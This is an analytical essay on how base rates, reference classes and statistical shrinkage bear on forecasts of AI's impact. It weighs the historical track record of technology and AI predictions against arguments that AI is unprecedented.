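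If only one class is the right guide, and each class is weighted by the probability that it is the right one, the rules of probability call for the arithmetic mean of their rates. The classes with the highest rates then dominate the result, and anyone can raise it by adding another such class. The geometric mean has the opposite fault, because very low rates can pull it down sharply. If the geometric mean is 0.1 per cent, adding a class with a rate of one in a billion and a tenth of the total weight reduces it to about a quarter of that. A rate of zero would reduce it to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced his zeros with the next-lowest figure.

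When a forecast averages over several classes and updates their weights as evidence comes in, including a very optimistic class can also make the result more pessimistic than including a moderate one would. A comment on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, describes somebody who begins with a 20 per cent belief that human-level AI is impossible and an 80 per cent belief in Laplace's rule. The rule made early success so likely that decades of failure count heavily against it. By 2020, this person would be more than 90 per cent sure that such AI is impossible, and would give it less than a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, compared with 20 per cent under Laplace's rule alone.

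Giving more weight to classes that resemble AI more closely helps only if forecasters know which resemblances matter. The atomic bomb and the nuclear reactor are similar in energy per kilogram, but the bomb's impact was a poor guide to the reactor's. Knowing in advance that this resemblance would mislead required a model of how each technology would affect the world, and the outside view was meant to avoid the need for such a model.

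The choice of classes may matter more than their exact weights. On Freitas-Groff's figures, someone who gives 90 per cent of the weight to the arrival of a capable species and 10 per cent to known threats gets an average extinction risk of 6.0 per cent. Reversing the weights gives 0.7 per cent, a ninefold difference. Leaving out the species class altogether gives 0.005 per cent, which is less than a thousandth of the figure for that class alone.

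The remaining remedy is to fix the class before seeing its base rate, which prevents people from shopping for a result. This works well for insurers, who can test a rule on thousands of customers. If two rules disagree about many of them, insurers can tell from the deaths which rule is worse. It is much harder for AI, because everyone who chooses a class already knows roughly what happened to the mammoths and to nuclear power, and there will be only one arrival of advanced AI to check the choice against. People can also redraw the boundaries of a class afterwards. If a small team makes a sudden breakthrough, someone who expected steady progress in crowded fields can say that the team's approach was a new and empty field. The same could be said of heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers took it up, even though many people were already flying balloons.

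A rule for choosing classes is easier to test than a forecast about AI, because researchers can apply the rule to other technologies. In the discussion of the *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a commenter suggested that Davidson's starting values should also work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson's formula implies that about one such project in seven will succeed within fifty years of serious work. Researchers could test this by choosing ambitious goals from research proposals of the 1960s and 1970s, without looking up the outcomes, and then counting the successes.

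## How far known properties should override a base rate

Few mushroom species are deadly, so a person who knows only that something is a mushroom can assign a low probability to dying from eating it. If a chemist then finds a lethal dose of amatoxin, the poison in death caps, in that mushroom, the finding screens off the base rate, meaning that the rarity of deadly species no longer affects the estimate. If a stranger merely says the mushroom looks deadly, the estimate should still depend a good deal on that rarity, and on how often strangers are wrong about mushrooms.

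Much of the disagreement about advanced AI is over whether what people know about its special properties is more like the chemist's finding or the stranger's remark.

### Going by the property

Most technologies had little effect for understandable reasons. A better cotton gin or a faster ship did one job well, but people still had to design it, run it, repair it and think of the next improvement. A machine able to do most cognitive work could take over much of this, including the invention of further machines. Past technologies all lacked this ability, so their record may be a poor guide to the effects of a machine that has it.

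*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, contrasts earlier technologies, which complemented human thinking, with AI, which emulates it. The essay accepts that many past predictions of radical change were wrong, but argues that reasoning from those failures, taken to its limit, would imply that no change can ever be greater than the ones before it. Anyone who had reasoned that way in 1750 would have ruled out the industrial revolution. In a comment on AgentMa's forum post *But AI is Different* (2026), Vivek S thinks it would be "dubious" to conclude that AI won't automate all cognitive work because electricity, television and telephones did not, given that AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so than any of them had.

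A critic of Paul Christiano's views on AI progress drew a comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If physicists had serious reasons to fear that it would create a black hole, people would check the physics. Nobody would dismiss the fear because the machine cost too small a share of the world's income to destroy the world.

The argument can be put in odds, with figures that are purely illustrative. Suppose that one technology in 1,000 has had a very large impact, and that half of these technologies had a certain property, compared with 0.1 per cent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500, so for a technology that certainly has the property

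posterior odds = 1/999 × 500 = 500/999

which is a probability of about 33 per cent. The same result is easier to see by counting. Out of 10,000 technologies, 10 had a very large impact, and 5 of those had the property. About 10 of the other 9,990 had it too. So of the 15 technologies with the property, 5 had a very large impact.

The 0.1 per cent is the weakest figure in this calculation. If 1 per cent of modest technologies had the property, the answer would fall to about 5 per cent, and if only 0.01 per cent had it, the answer would rise to 83 per cent. The share depends on how one describes the property. Many technologies with a modest impact have taken over most of the work in one occupation, such as threshing grain, connecting telephone calls or adding up columns of figures. The ability to do most of the cognitive work in every occupation is far more distinctive, but there are no past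 cases to count, so any figure for it is a guess.

Even a likelihood ratio of 500 does not make the base rate irrelevant. With that ratio, prior odds of 1 to 999 give a probability of 33 per cent, while prior odds of 1 to 99 give 83 per cent. Strictly speaking, a property screens off the fact that AI is a technology only if forecasters who know about the property would give the same probability whatever the base rate for technologies was. The chemist works directly from the dose and what it does to a human liver, rather than adjusting the share of species that are deadly. The equivalent for AI is to work out what a machine with this ability would do and base the probability on that.

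Such a direct estimate still implies something about past technologies. If someone thinks that any technology with the property has a 90 per cent chance of a very large impact, and keeps the other figures, they must believe that only about 1 in 18,000 modest technologies had the property. If many more had it, the estimate is too high.

This argument is strong because advanced AI can, by definition, do most cognitive work. For the same reason, it only covers what would happen if such AI existed, and is no evidence that anyone will build it. Two people could agree that such AI would transform the economy and still disagree about whether the systems companies are building will become that capable.

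### Going by the record of such arguments

Nobody has yet seen advanced AI at work, so the claim that it will have extraordinary abilities and effects rests on argument. Lewis Strauss also had an argument that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". It did not, although the physical property on which his argument seemed to rest was real.

Suppose that experts predict a very large impact for 80 per cent of the technologies that go on to have one, and for 5 per cent of those that don't. The second figure is the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16, and

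posterior odds = 1/999 × 16 = 16/999

which is a probability of about 1.6 per cent. These figures are illustrative as well, and they describe rather good experts, who miss only one great technology in five and are wrong about only one modest technology in twenty. But out of 10,000 technologies, they would correctly pick out 8 and wrongly pick out about 500. For their prediction to bring the probability up to one half, their false-alarm rate would have to be 0.08 per cent. Old forecasts could show what the rate has actually been.

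The prior matters to both calculations:

| Prior probability of a very large impact | If the property is certain | If experts merely predict a very large impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 14% |

Judging the argument oneself, instead of relying on experts, also has a false-alarm rate. Most people who believed in past technologies that disappointed had presumably found the arguments for those technologies convincing.

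Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, noticed that people who study threats to humanity tend to worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable, on first hearing of such a threat, to put the chance of disaster at about 10 per cent. Someone who does so should also think that, if the question could be settled completely, there is a 90 per cent chance the threat would turn out not to be real. High concern about a threat may therefore reflect how little anyone knows about it.

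AgentMa, the forum writer, adds that scholars still disagree about how much the internet contributed to GDP and what ended slavery, even though both are well-documented past events. AgentMa infers that people who cannot agree on explanations of the past should be even worse at predicting an unprecedented machine by reasoning alone. AgentMa also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the factions of the Russian Revolution argued at length over "the working class" and "the people", but none of them anticipated how much economic development would depend on dispersed knowledge, voluntary exchange and entrepreneurs. Patel suspects that people debating AI today may be asking the wrong questions in the same way.

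These examples are good reasons to be uncertain, but weaker reasons to expect a small impact, because a consideration that everyone has missed could make the impact of AI larger as easily as smaller. Someone who uses them to defend a low forecast must also believe that the record of past technologies is a better guide where arguments fail. Robin Hanson seems to believe this. When a critic called his use of historical trends arbitrary, he complained that the critic offered "no other basis" for estimating the rates. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which quotes him, replies that each new advance in AI is a step of unknown size, and sees no reason to be more than 90 per cent sure that events will proceed at a pace humanity can survive. This is a reason to distrust confident reassurance, but it does not provide another basis for estimating the rates.

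### Using all the evidence once

The principle of total evidence requires a probability to take account of everything relevant that a person knows. This includes both what AI can do and how often people have been wrong about what machines will do. Someone who uses both can easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 8,000 and a probability of 89 per cent. But if experts predict a great impact because AI has the property, someone who already knows about the property learns little from their prediction. The property then screens off the experts' prediction as well as the base rate.

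The difficult case is the one in between, in which a technology may have the property but nobody is sure. Let *q* be the probability that it does, once someone has weighed all the arguments. With the earlier figures,

probability of a very large impact = *q* × 33% + (1 − *q*) × 0.05%

About 9,985 technologies lack the property, and only 5 of them had a very large impact, which gives the 0.05 per cent. The probability of a very large impact is therefore 17 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, and 3.4 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent.

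People who have only arguments that a technology has the property also need a base rate for the property. In this example, about 15 technologies in 10,000 have it. Suppose that people argue for it in 80 per cent of the cases where it is real and 5 per cent of the cases where it isn't. They will then argue for it in 12 technologies that have it and 499 that don't. That makes *q* about 2.3 per cent and the probability of a very large impact about 0.8 per cent. Two people using the same history and reasoning can therefore arrive at 33 per cent and 0.8 per cent if the first is certain that the technology has the property and the second has only heard arguments for it.

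A demonstration can change *q* much faster than another argument can. Before July 1945, someone outside the bomb project could reasonably have weighed the physicists' case against the long record of wonder weapons that failed. After the first test explosion, that record had no bearing on whether the bomb worked. How the bomb would affect war was still a separate question, and nuclear power shows how many obstacles can keep a technology that works from having a large impact.

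A property may also override the base rate for one outcome but not another. Vivek S thinks the history of other technologies is a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether it can eventually do all cognitive work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions are slow to adopt new tools, but treats this as a fact about institutions that will apply to AI regardless of its capabilities. A forecaster could, without contradiction, estimate the speed of adoption from past technologies and the eventual size of the effect from the property.

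### Shrinking a large estimate

Odds are convenient for yes-or-no outcomes, but forecasters often estimate the size of an effect, for example that AI will matter 10,000 times as much as a typical technology. Shrinkage means pulling a noisy estimate like this towards the average of its class.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that an estimate needs adjusting if it is noisy and far from what is normal. This holds even if the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. He was criticising donors who chose charities by multiplying together several rough guesses and often defended the result as unbiased.

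His simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews, each giving the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. Three reviews are too few to show that a beer is nearly perfect, even if the reviewers are honest.

For estimates without a number of reviews, Karnofsky proposed a formula whose mathematics Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up. It assumes that both the class and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, or bell curves:

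adjusted estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a more uncertain figure gets less weight.

Karnofsky mentions that the formula also works on a log scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, and this suits technologies better because their impacts differ so widely. Let 0 be the impact of a typical technology, 1 ten times as much, 2 a hundred times as much, and so on. Suppose that the class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that AI is a 4, or 10,000 times the typical impact. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the adjusted figure is

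4 / (1 + 2²) = 0.8

or about 6 times the typical impact. If the error is only 0.5, it is

4 / (1 + 0.5²) = 3.2

or about 1,600 times the typical impact. The original estimate is the same in both cases, so how much a forecaster should believe depends almost entirely on how the estimate was made.

The figure of 0.8 gives the median. Very large impacts remain possible, and they raise the average to about 53 times the typical impact, compared with 14 times before the estimate. A rough estimate can therefore be worth acting on even when it is much too high to believe.

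As Karnofsky emphasised, estimates become more reliable when several separate lines of reasoning support them. If sixteen people each arrived at 4 with an error of 2, and their errors were independent, the error in their average would be 2/√16, or 0.5, and the adjusted figure would rise from 0.8 to 3.2. If all sixteen had based their estimates on the same book, the adjusted figure would stay near 0.8. The number of experts who expect AI to have a large impact is therefore less informative than the number of different reasons they have.

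The way technologies attract attention is another source of exaggeration. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's essay as a proposed answer to the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. Suppose that ten technologies all have exactly the typical impact, and that forecasters' estimates are unbiased but typically off by about 2 orders of magnitude. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 3 orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, too high. People who debate a technology because its forecasts are the most dramatic should expect those forecasts to be too high for the same reason.

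Karnofsky also applied the formula to extravagant claims with almost no support, such as a stranger's threat to harm an enormous number of people by magic unless he is given ten dollars. Karnofsky assumed that a claim of size *X* has an error of the same size. On an ordinary scale, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so beyond a certain point a bigger claim deserves less weight. A common alternative is to assume that the threat is 99.99 per cent likely to be false and multiply the harm by the remaining 0.01 per cent, which makes paying look worthwhile if the number of people is large enough.

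This result weakens the argument that AI matters even if the chance of disaster is tiny, but only if the error grows as fast as the claim and extreme values are as rare as they are in a bell curve.

### Why heavy tails shrink less

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments on GiveWell's essay that donors should adjust their estimates, but doubted that normal or log-normal distributions were right for cases like the stranger's threat. He thought the log-normal was a useful approximation for health programmes but wrong at both ends, because some programmes do harm and others save so much money that their benefit per dollar has no upper limit. Karnofsky replied that he found such distributions more reasonable for extreme risks than Ord did, and that most of his argument did not depend on them.

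The shape of the distribution of technologies' impacts matters a good deal. If impacts follow a bell curve on the log scale, each further step away from the average cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, an impact of 4 is about 1/33 as probable as an impact of 3, and an impact of 5 is about 1/90 as probable as an impact of 4. Much of any estimate far from the average therefore has to be error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, each step of the same length on the log scale cuts the probability by the same factor, so a very high estimate is easier to believe.

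The table compares a bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which falls off at a constant rate on both sides of its mean. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and the error in the estimate is 0.5.

| Estimate | Adjusted with a bell curve | Adjusted with a heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 7.65 |

The bell curve reduces every estimate by a fifth. The heavier tail subtracts about 0.35 from each, which is a small part of an estimate of 8. With the heavier tail, an estimate of 4 ends up at about 4,400 times the typical impact, compared with 1,600 with the bell curve.

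But a heavy tail makes little difference when the estimate is imprecise. If the error is 2 instead of 0.5, an estimate of 4 shrinks to about 0.8 under both distributions. People who expect AI to have a great impact can fairly point out that the distribution of past impacts has a heavy tail, but they still need a reasonably precise argument that AI belongs in that tail.

The width of the distribution is as uncertain as its shape. If impacts have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the rough estimate of 4 shrinks under a bell curve to 2.0, or a hundred times the typical impact, instead of 0.8. BeerAdvocate faced a smaller version of this problem when choosing how much weight to give its average. Karnofsky believed that the site had once given the average more weight, and that little-known beers overtook the famous ones when it reduced that weight. He found no formal justification for adding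 ten extra reviews instead of one or a hundred. Amodei said that he meant the mathematics to show why rough estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculation would be much harder, a caution that also applies to any figure for AI.

### Claims that no evidence could count against

In a post, AgentMa makes the more serious accusation that people who argue from AI's special properties have made their claim "self-sealing", and gives three examples. People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so perhaps they can control AI, but the reply is that superintelligence is more capable and more alien than any slave. Humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, so perhaps AI won't either, but the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find ways to do so. Current AI does not rapidly improve itself, because it needs more computing power, but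 the reply is that a better system will get around the limits that seem to hold it back.

According to AgentMa, three arguments make these answers possible. The first is that superintelligence lies outside every sample, so no comparison applies to it. The second is that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. The third is that, since nobody has specified the system in detail, it can differ from past cases in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people who know the same facts can put the risk from AI at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

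The accusation is that every observation is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. If so, each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. No evidence could then count against the claim, but its supporters could not cite progress in AI as evidence for it either.

The best reply is to say in advance what the property is and how to test for it. In a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano pointed out that researchers can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human input. They can also measure how long a task takes and how good the result is. Suppose someone who expects AI to take over AI research gives a system a 60 per cent chance of passing a particular test within a year, while a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Four passes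 on independent tests like this one would turn odds of 1 to 999 into slightly better than even.

Yudkowsky was less confident that early measurements would reveal much. He thought that progress goes "whooosh" at some sufficiently high level, as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. He compared the request for earlier predictions to asking what *Homo erectus* implied about global warming. He could be right, since a threshold might leave few traces until something crosses it. But someone who believes in a threshold can still say roughly where it is and what should happen beyond it. Otherwise, they can explain any system that fails to transform the world by saying it was below the threshold.

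Sceptics can protect their claim in the same way. Luci, apparently an AI agent, points out in a comment on *But AI is Different* that forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as exempting it from one. If historians cannot explain the past, that weakens confident comparisons with it as much as confident claims that AI is different. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain and, given the stakes, cautious.

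The chess master David Levy was a sceptic who committed himself to testable predictions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that in 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch the following year. Levy's predictions were specific enough for everyone to see that the first was right and the second wrong. Other sceptics responded to Deep Blue's victory by deciding that chess had needed only brute force, and that the real test of intelligence was Go or language. They may have been right about chess, but they would have been more convincing if they had said so before the match.

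### Checking the argument against other technologies

Christiano suggested checking some arguments about AI by asking what else they would apply to, which is faster than waiting for tests of AI. In the online debate about AI progress, he reasoned that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches. In fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual on most measures. The argument that AI will advance abruptly because a small group might find a powerful new idea applies equally well to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If the argument is good, abrupt advances should be common in the histories of those technologies too.

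Christiano's test is a way to estimate the false-alarm rate of an argument rather than of experts. If people could have made the same argument about nearly every technology, including the many that never jumped, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it should barely change anyone's mind, however persuasive it sounds. An argument that fits only the technologies that jumped has a high ratio. Christiano accepted that the case for nuclear weapons was such an argument, but he had not yet heard a comparable one for AI. He was arguing only against abruptness, and even so he put the chance of a fast transition at about 30 per cent, defining it as the world economy doubling in one year without first having doubled in four.

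The critic who had compared AI to the particle accelerator replied that Christiano's test might not capture the importance of new ideas. A new idea often starts out only slightly better than existing technology, because turning it into a product takes a lot of work. It may therefore change the rate of progress without causing a visible jump, and a graph could look mostly smooth even if a few ideas caused much of the rise. The critic added that turning an idea into a product takes less work for software than for solar panels or reactors, so new ideas might show up more suddenly in AI.

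Christiano largely accepted this picture but concluded that people in a large field can watch a new technology catch up with the old one. He thought that a new technology usually starts out worse, as solar power, digital computers and early cars did, and that people in such a field notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. The critic thought this might give a few years' warning, but that someone looking a decade ahead could still be surprised by a technology that does not yet exist.

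Katja Grace applied much the same test to the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. In her 2021 interview with Filan, she pointed out that people already write software that immediately helps them write better software, and that this feedback had not so far been "terrifying". She agreed that a tighter loop should run faster, other things being equal, but wanted a quantitative model of how much faster. She also checked the claim that AI moves quickly from mediocre human performance to far beyond the best people. In the cases her project had examined, AI took about 38 years to get from beginner to top human level in draughts, 30 in chess, 30 in Go and 21 in the video game *StarCraft*. It took only about three years in one image-recognition task, although human performance there was poorly measured.

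These cases count against the general claim that the human range is narrow and machines cross it quickly. They count less against a claim about systems that learn many tasks at once, because chess programs could not use what they learned to play anything else. Grace described how progress that carries over between tasks might produce a jump. If programmers had spent decades improving at chess and then somebody wrote a program for a slightly different game, progress at the new game would go from nothing to excellent almost at once. Anyone using her example to argue about AI would have to say which abilities carry over, and show that they carry over more easily than in earlier software.

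## How often predictions of great impact came true

To measure experts' false-alarm rate directly, somebody would have to list many minor technologies and search old books, newspapers and company reports to see how many experts had once expected to change the world. Nobody seems to have done this. Researchers have instead started from old predictions and counted how many came true, which is easier but doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

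### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional forecasting. It lists a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 3 ("not yet") to 5 (a prediction that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45 per cent of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

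The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any other field. He suggested that forecasts about computers did better because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a reliable trend to extend.

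Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that they were hugely overconfident. He considered whether they might have meant something weaker, but they also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to 83 per cent, so they must have thought the main hundred more likely than that.

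In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) also looked back at the Hudson Institute's work. He argued that anyone who in 1966 had projected forward the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and everyday life would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. He mentions automated grocery shops, which were technically feasible by the time he wrote but which customers didn't want. A forecaster could therefore have been right that such shops would be possible but wrong that they would change how people buy food.

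### Capability and impact in three writers' predictions

The largest of these collections separates predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so the two can be compared. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose writers famous for their fiction so that their fame would not depend on having forecast well. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the total, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

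Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives figures for all the predictions and for those about capability. Subtracting the second from the first gives the middle column below. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

| Writer | Correct about what technology could do | Correct about its interaction with the economy or culture | Correct overall |
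|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

All three writers were worse at predicting what people would do with a technology than at predicting the technology itself. This is the best evidence in these studies that forecasts of impact are less reliable than forecasts of capability. But the middle column includes small effects as well as large ones, and more than half of all the predictions are Clarke's.

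A hit rate also means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Arb rated the difficulty of each one, and Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, compared with 10 of 21 for Asimov and 14 of 24 for Clarke. In 1964, Asimov made the far from obvious prediction that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He thought current forecasts about AI deserve more trust because people have put far more work into them. However, Kahn and Wiener's book drew on five years of research, and its predictions still did poorly.

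### How the scoring changes the result

Arb marked another 69 of the three writers' predictions as ambiguous. Counting these as wrong would reduce the overall hit rate from 44 to 37 per cent, and counting them as right would raise it to 52. Some of the other marks are debatable too. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb at first counted this as correct, apparently because of autopilots. After a reader objected, the researcher who collected the data agreed to change it to ambiguous. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score some of Asimov's predictions by the same rules, and its marks matched Arb's in only 7 of 10 cases.

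The software engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and put the accuracy of the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. Several others' predictions were too vague to score. A widely repeated figure for Kurzweil is 86 per cent, but Luu got 7 per cent by checking the list of predictions that a prominent article cited for that figure. Other assessors, whose work Karnofsky summarises, found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

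Kurzweil extended trends, a method that seems to have worked well for computers in 1967 but works only if the trend is real and continues. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade they would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu points out that American life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years a year, with no sign of acceleration.

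Different definitions of success can produce equally large differences. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked up to ten senior army scientists to assess each one. The average accuracy was 76 per cent. A forecast counted as entirely true if any developed country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. Kott and Perconti also describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 per cent of forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded. In that study, the predicted event had to happen, and its date could be wrong by at most 30 per cent of the forecast's length, or six years for a 20-year forecast. A 20-year forecast of a technology that arrived ten years late would therefore count as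 a failure, however large the technology's eventual impact.

Kott and Perconti chose technical readiness because, they reasoned, nobody can observe a weapon's impact until there is a war, and armies often don't buy new weapons until they need them. Their 76 per cent figure is therefore a good reason to take engineers seriously about what they can build in 20 or 30 years, but it is almost no evidence about how much impact those technologies will have.

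### Disappointments and dismissals

Sales forecasts are closer to forecasts of impact. The business scholar Steven Schnaars collected many of them in his book *Megamistakes* (1989). According to Woudhuysen's review *Back to the future again*, published that year, Schnaars estimated that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets materialised.

One of Schnaars's main examples is AT&T's picture telephone. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book, includes a 1969 article from the company's laboratories suggesting that the service could benefit people as much as the telephone had. A study for AT&T that year predicted that America would have 3 million picture telephones by 1985. The equipment worked, and one company that tested it loved it, but most customers would not pay so much to see the person they were talking to. Schnaars thought forecasters had gone wrong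 by comparing the picture telephone with meeting in person, when its real competitor was the ordinary telephone.

The fax machine seemed to be another failure for almost twenty years. In 1968, when only 4,000 were in use for business letters, an executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Annual sales did not reach even 300,000 until 1987, after the machines had become much faster and cheaper. Video calling, the main idea of the picture telephone, has since succeeded too, though on smartphones and computers that people mostly bought for other reasons. So whether an old prediction counts as a false alarm can depend on when somebody checks it and whether a different device doing the same job counts. Nuclear power is just as hard to classify, because it is useful but has fallen far short of its forecasts.

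Schnaars considered the computer industry the great exception because even boastful forecasts about it came true. John Mauchly, who helped build one of the first electronic computers, predicted in 1962 that businessmen would carry computers in their pockets by the 1980s. His date was somewhat early, but few forecasts this optimistic would have come as close in any other industry.

Experts have also dismissed technologies that later mattered a great deal. Quartz cites Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, who said that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and a banker who thought that Pennsylvania's oil would never amount to anything. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the success of mobile telephones surprised even some of the people who invented and promoted them.

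These stories do not show how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology. People repeat Kelvin's remark about aeroplanes because it was wrong, and hardly anyone collects the remarks of engineers who correctly said that a machine would fail. Wrong forecasts of success, by contrast, tend to be forgotten, since a company whose product did not change the world has little reason to remind anyone that it predicted otherwise. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list prescient forecasts, while people who doubt it list ridiculous ones.

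Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from systematic studies instead, but found even these hard to use. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and their results usually can't be compared with those of a simple method, such as extending a trend. It is also hard to choose forecasters fairly. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein may have stayed famous partly because their imagined futures aged well. Luu says he chose his more accurate forecasters from memory, after everyone on the independent list had done badly.

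### The record of predictions about AI

Predictions of great advances in AI have often been premature. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they plainly could not. In a 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson counted earlier booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s. Most histories would add the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Hanson recalled that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess would be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate how many other kinds of problem there were.

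Four AI booms have ended without human-level AI, which is a good reason to distrust predictions of its imminent arrival that rest only on impressive recent demonstrations. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to have little impact when it does arrive. If people keep predicting a technology too early, their predictions will fail until it arrives, whether or not it turns out to be important. Simon and Newell, for example, predicted a computer chess champion too early, but a computer did eventually become champion.

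Some recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In an earlier study, it found that both specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on three other tests.

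The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as one reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, but the leading four had solved three between them. With so few problems, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. Still, the forecasters were predicting the best score on this test, and they were off by about five years.

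Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was basically right on two tests and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, the computer-security test Cybench, it was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents seem to have relied on the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. So experts have recently sometimes underestimated AI's capabilities, but the evidence covers only a few tests over a few years.

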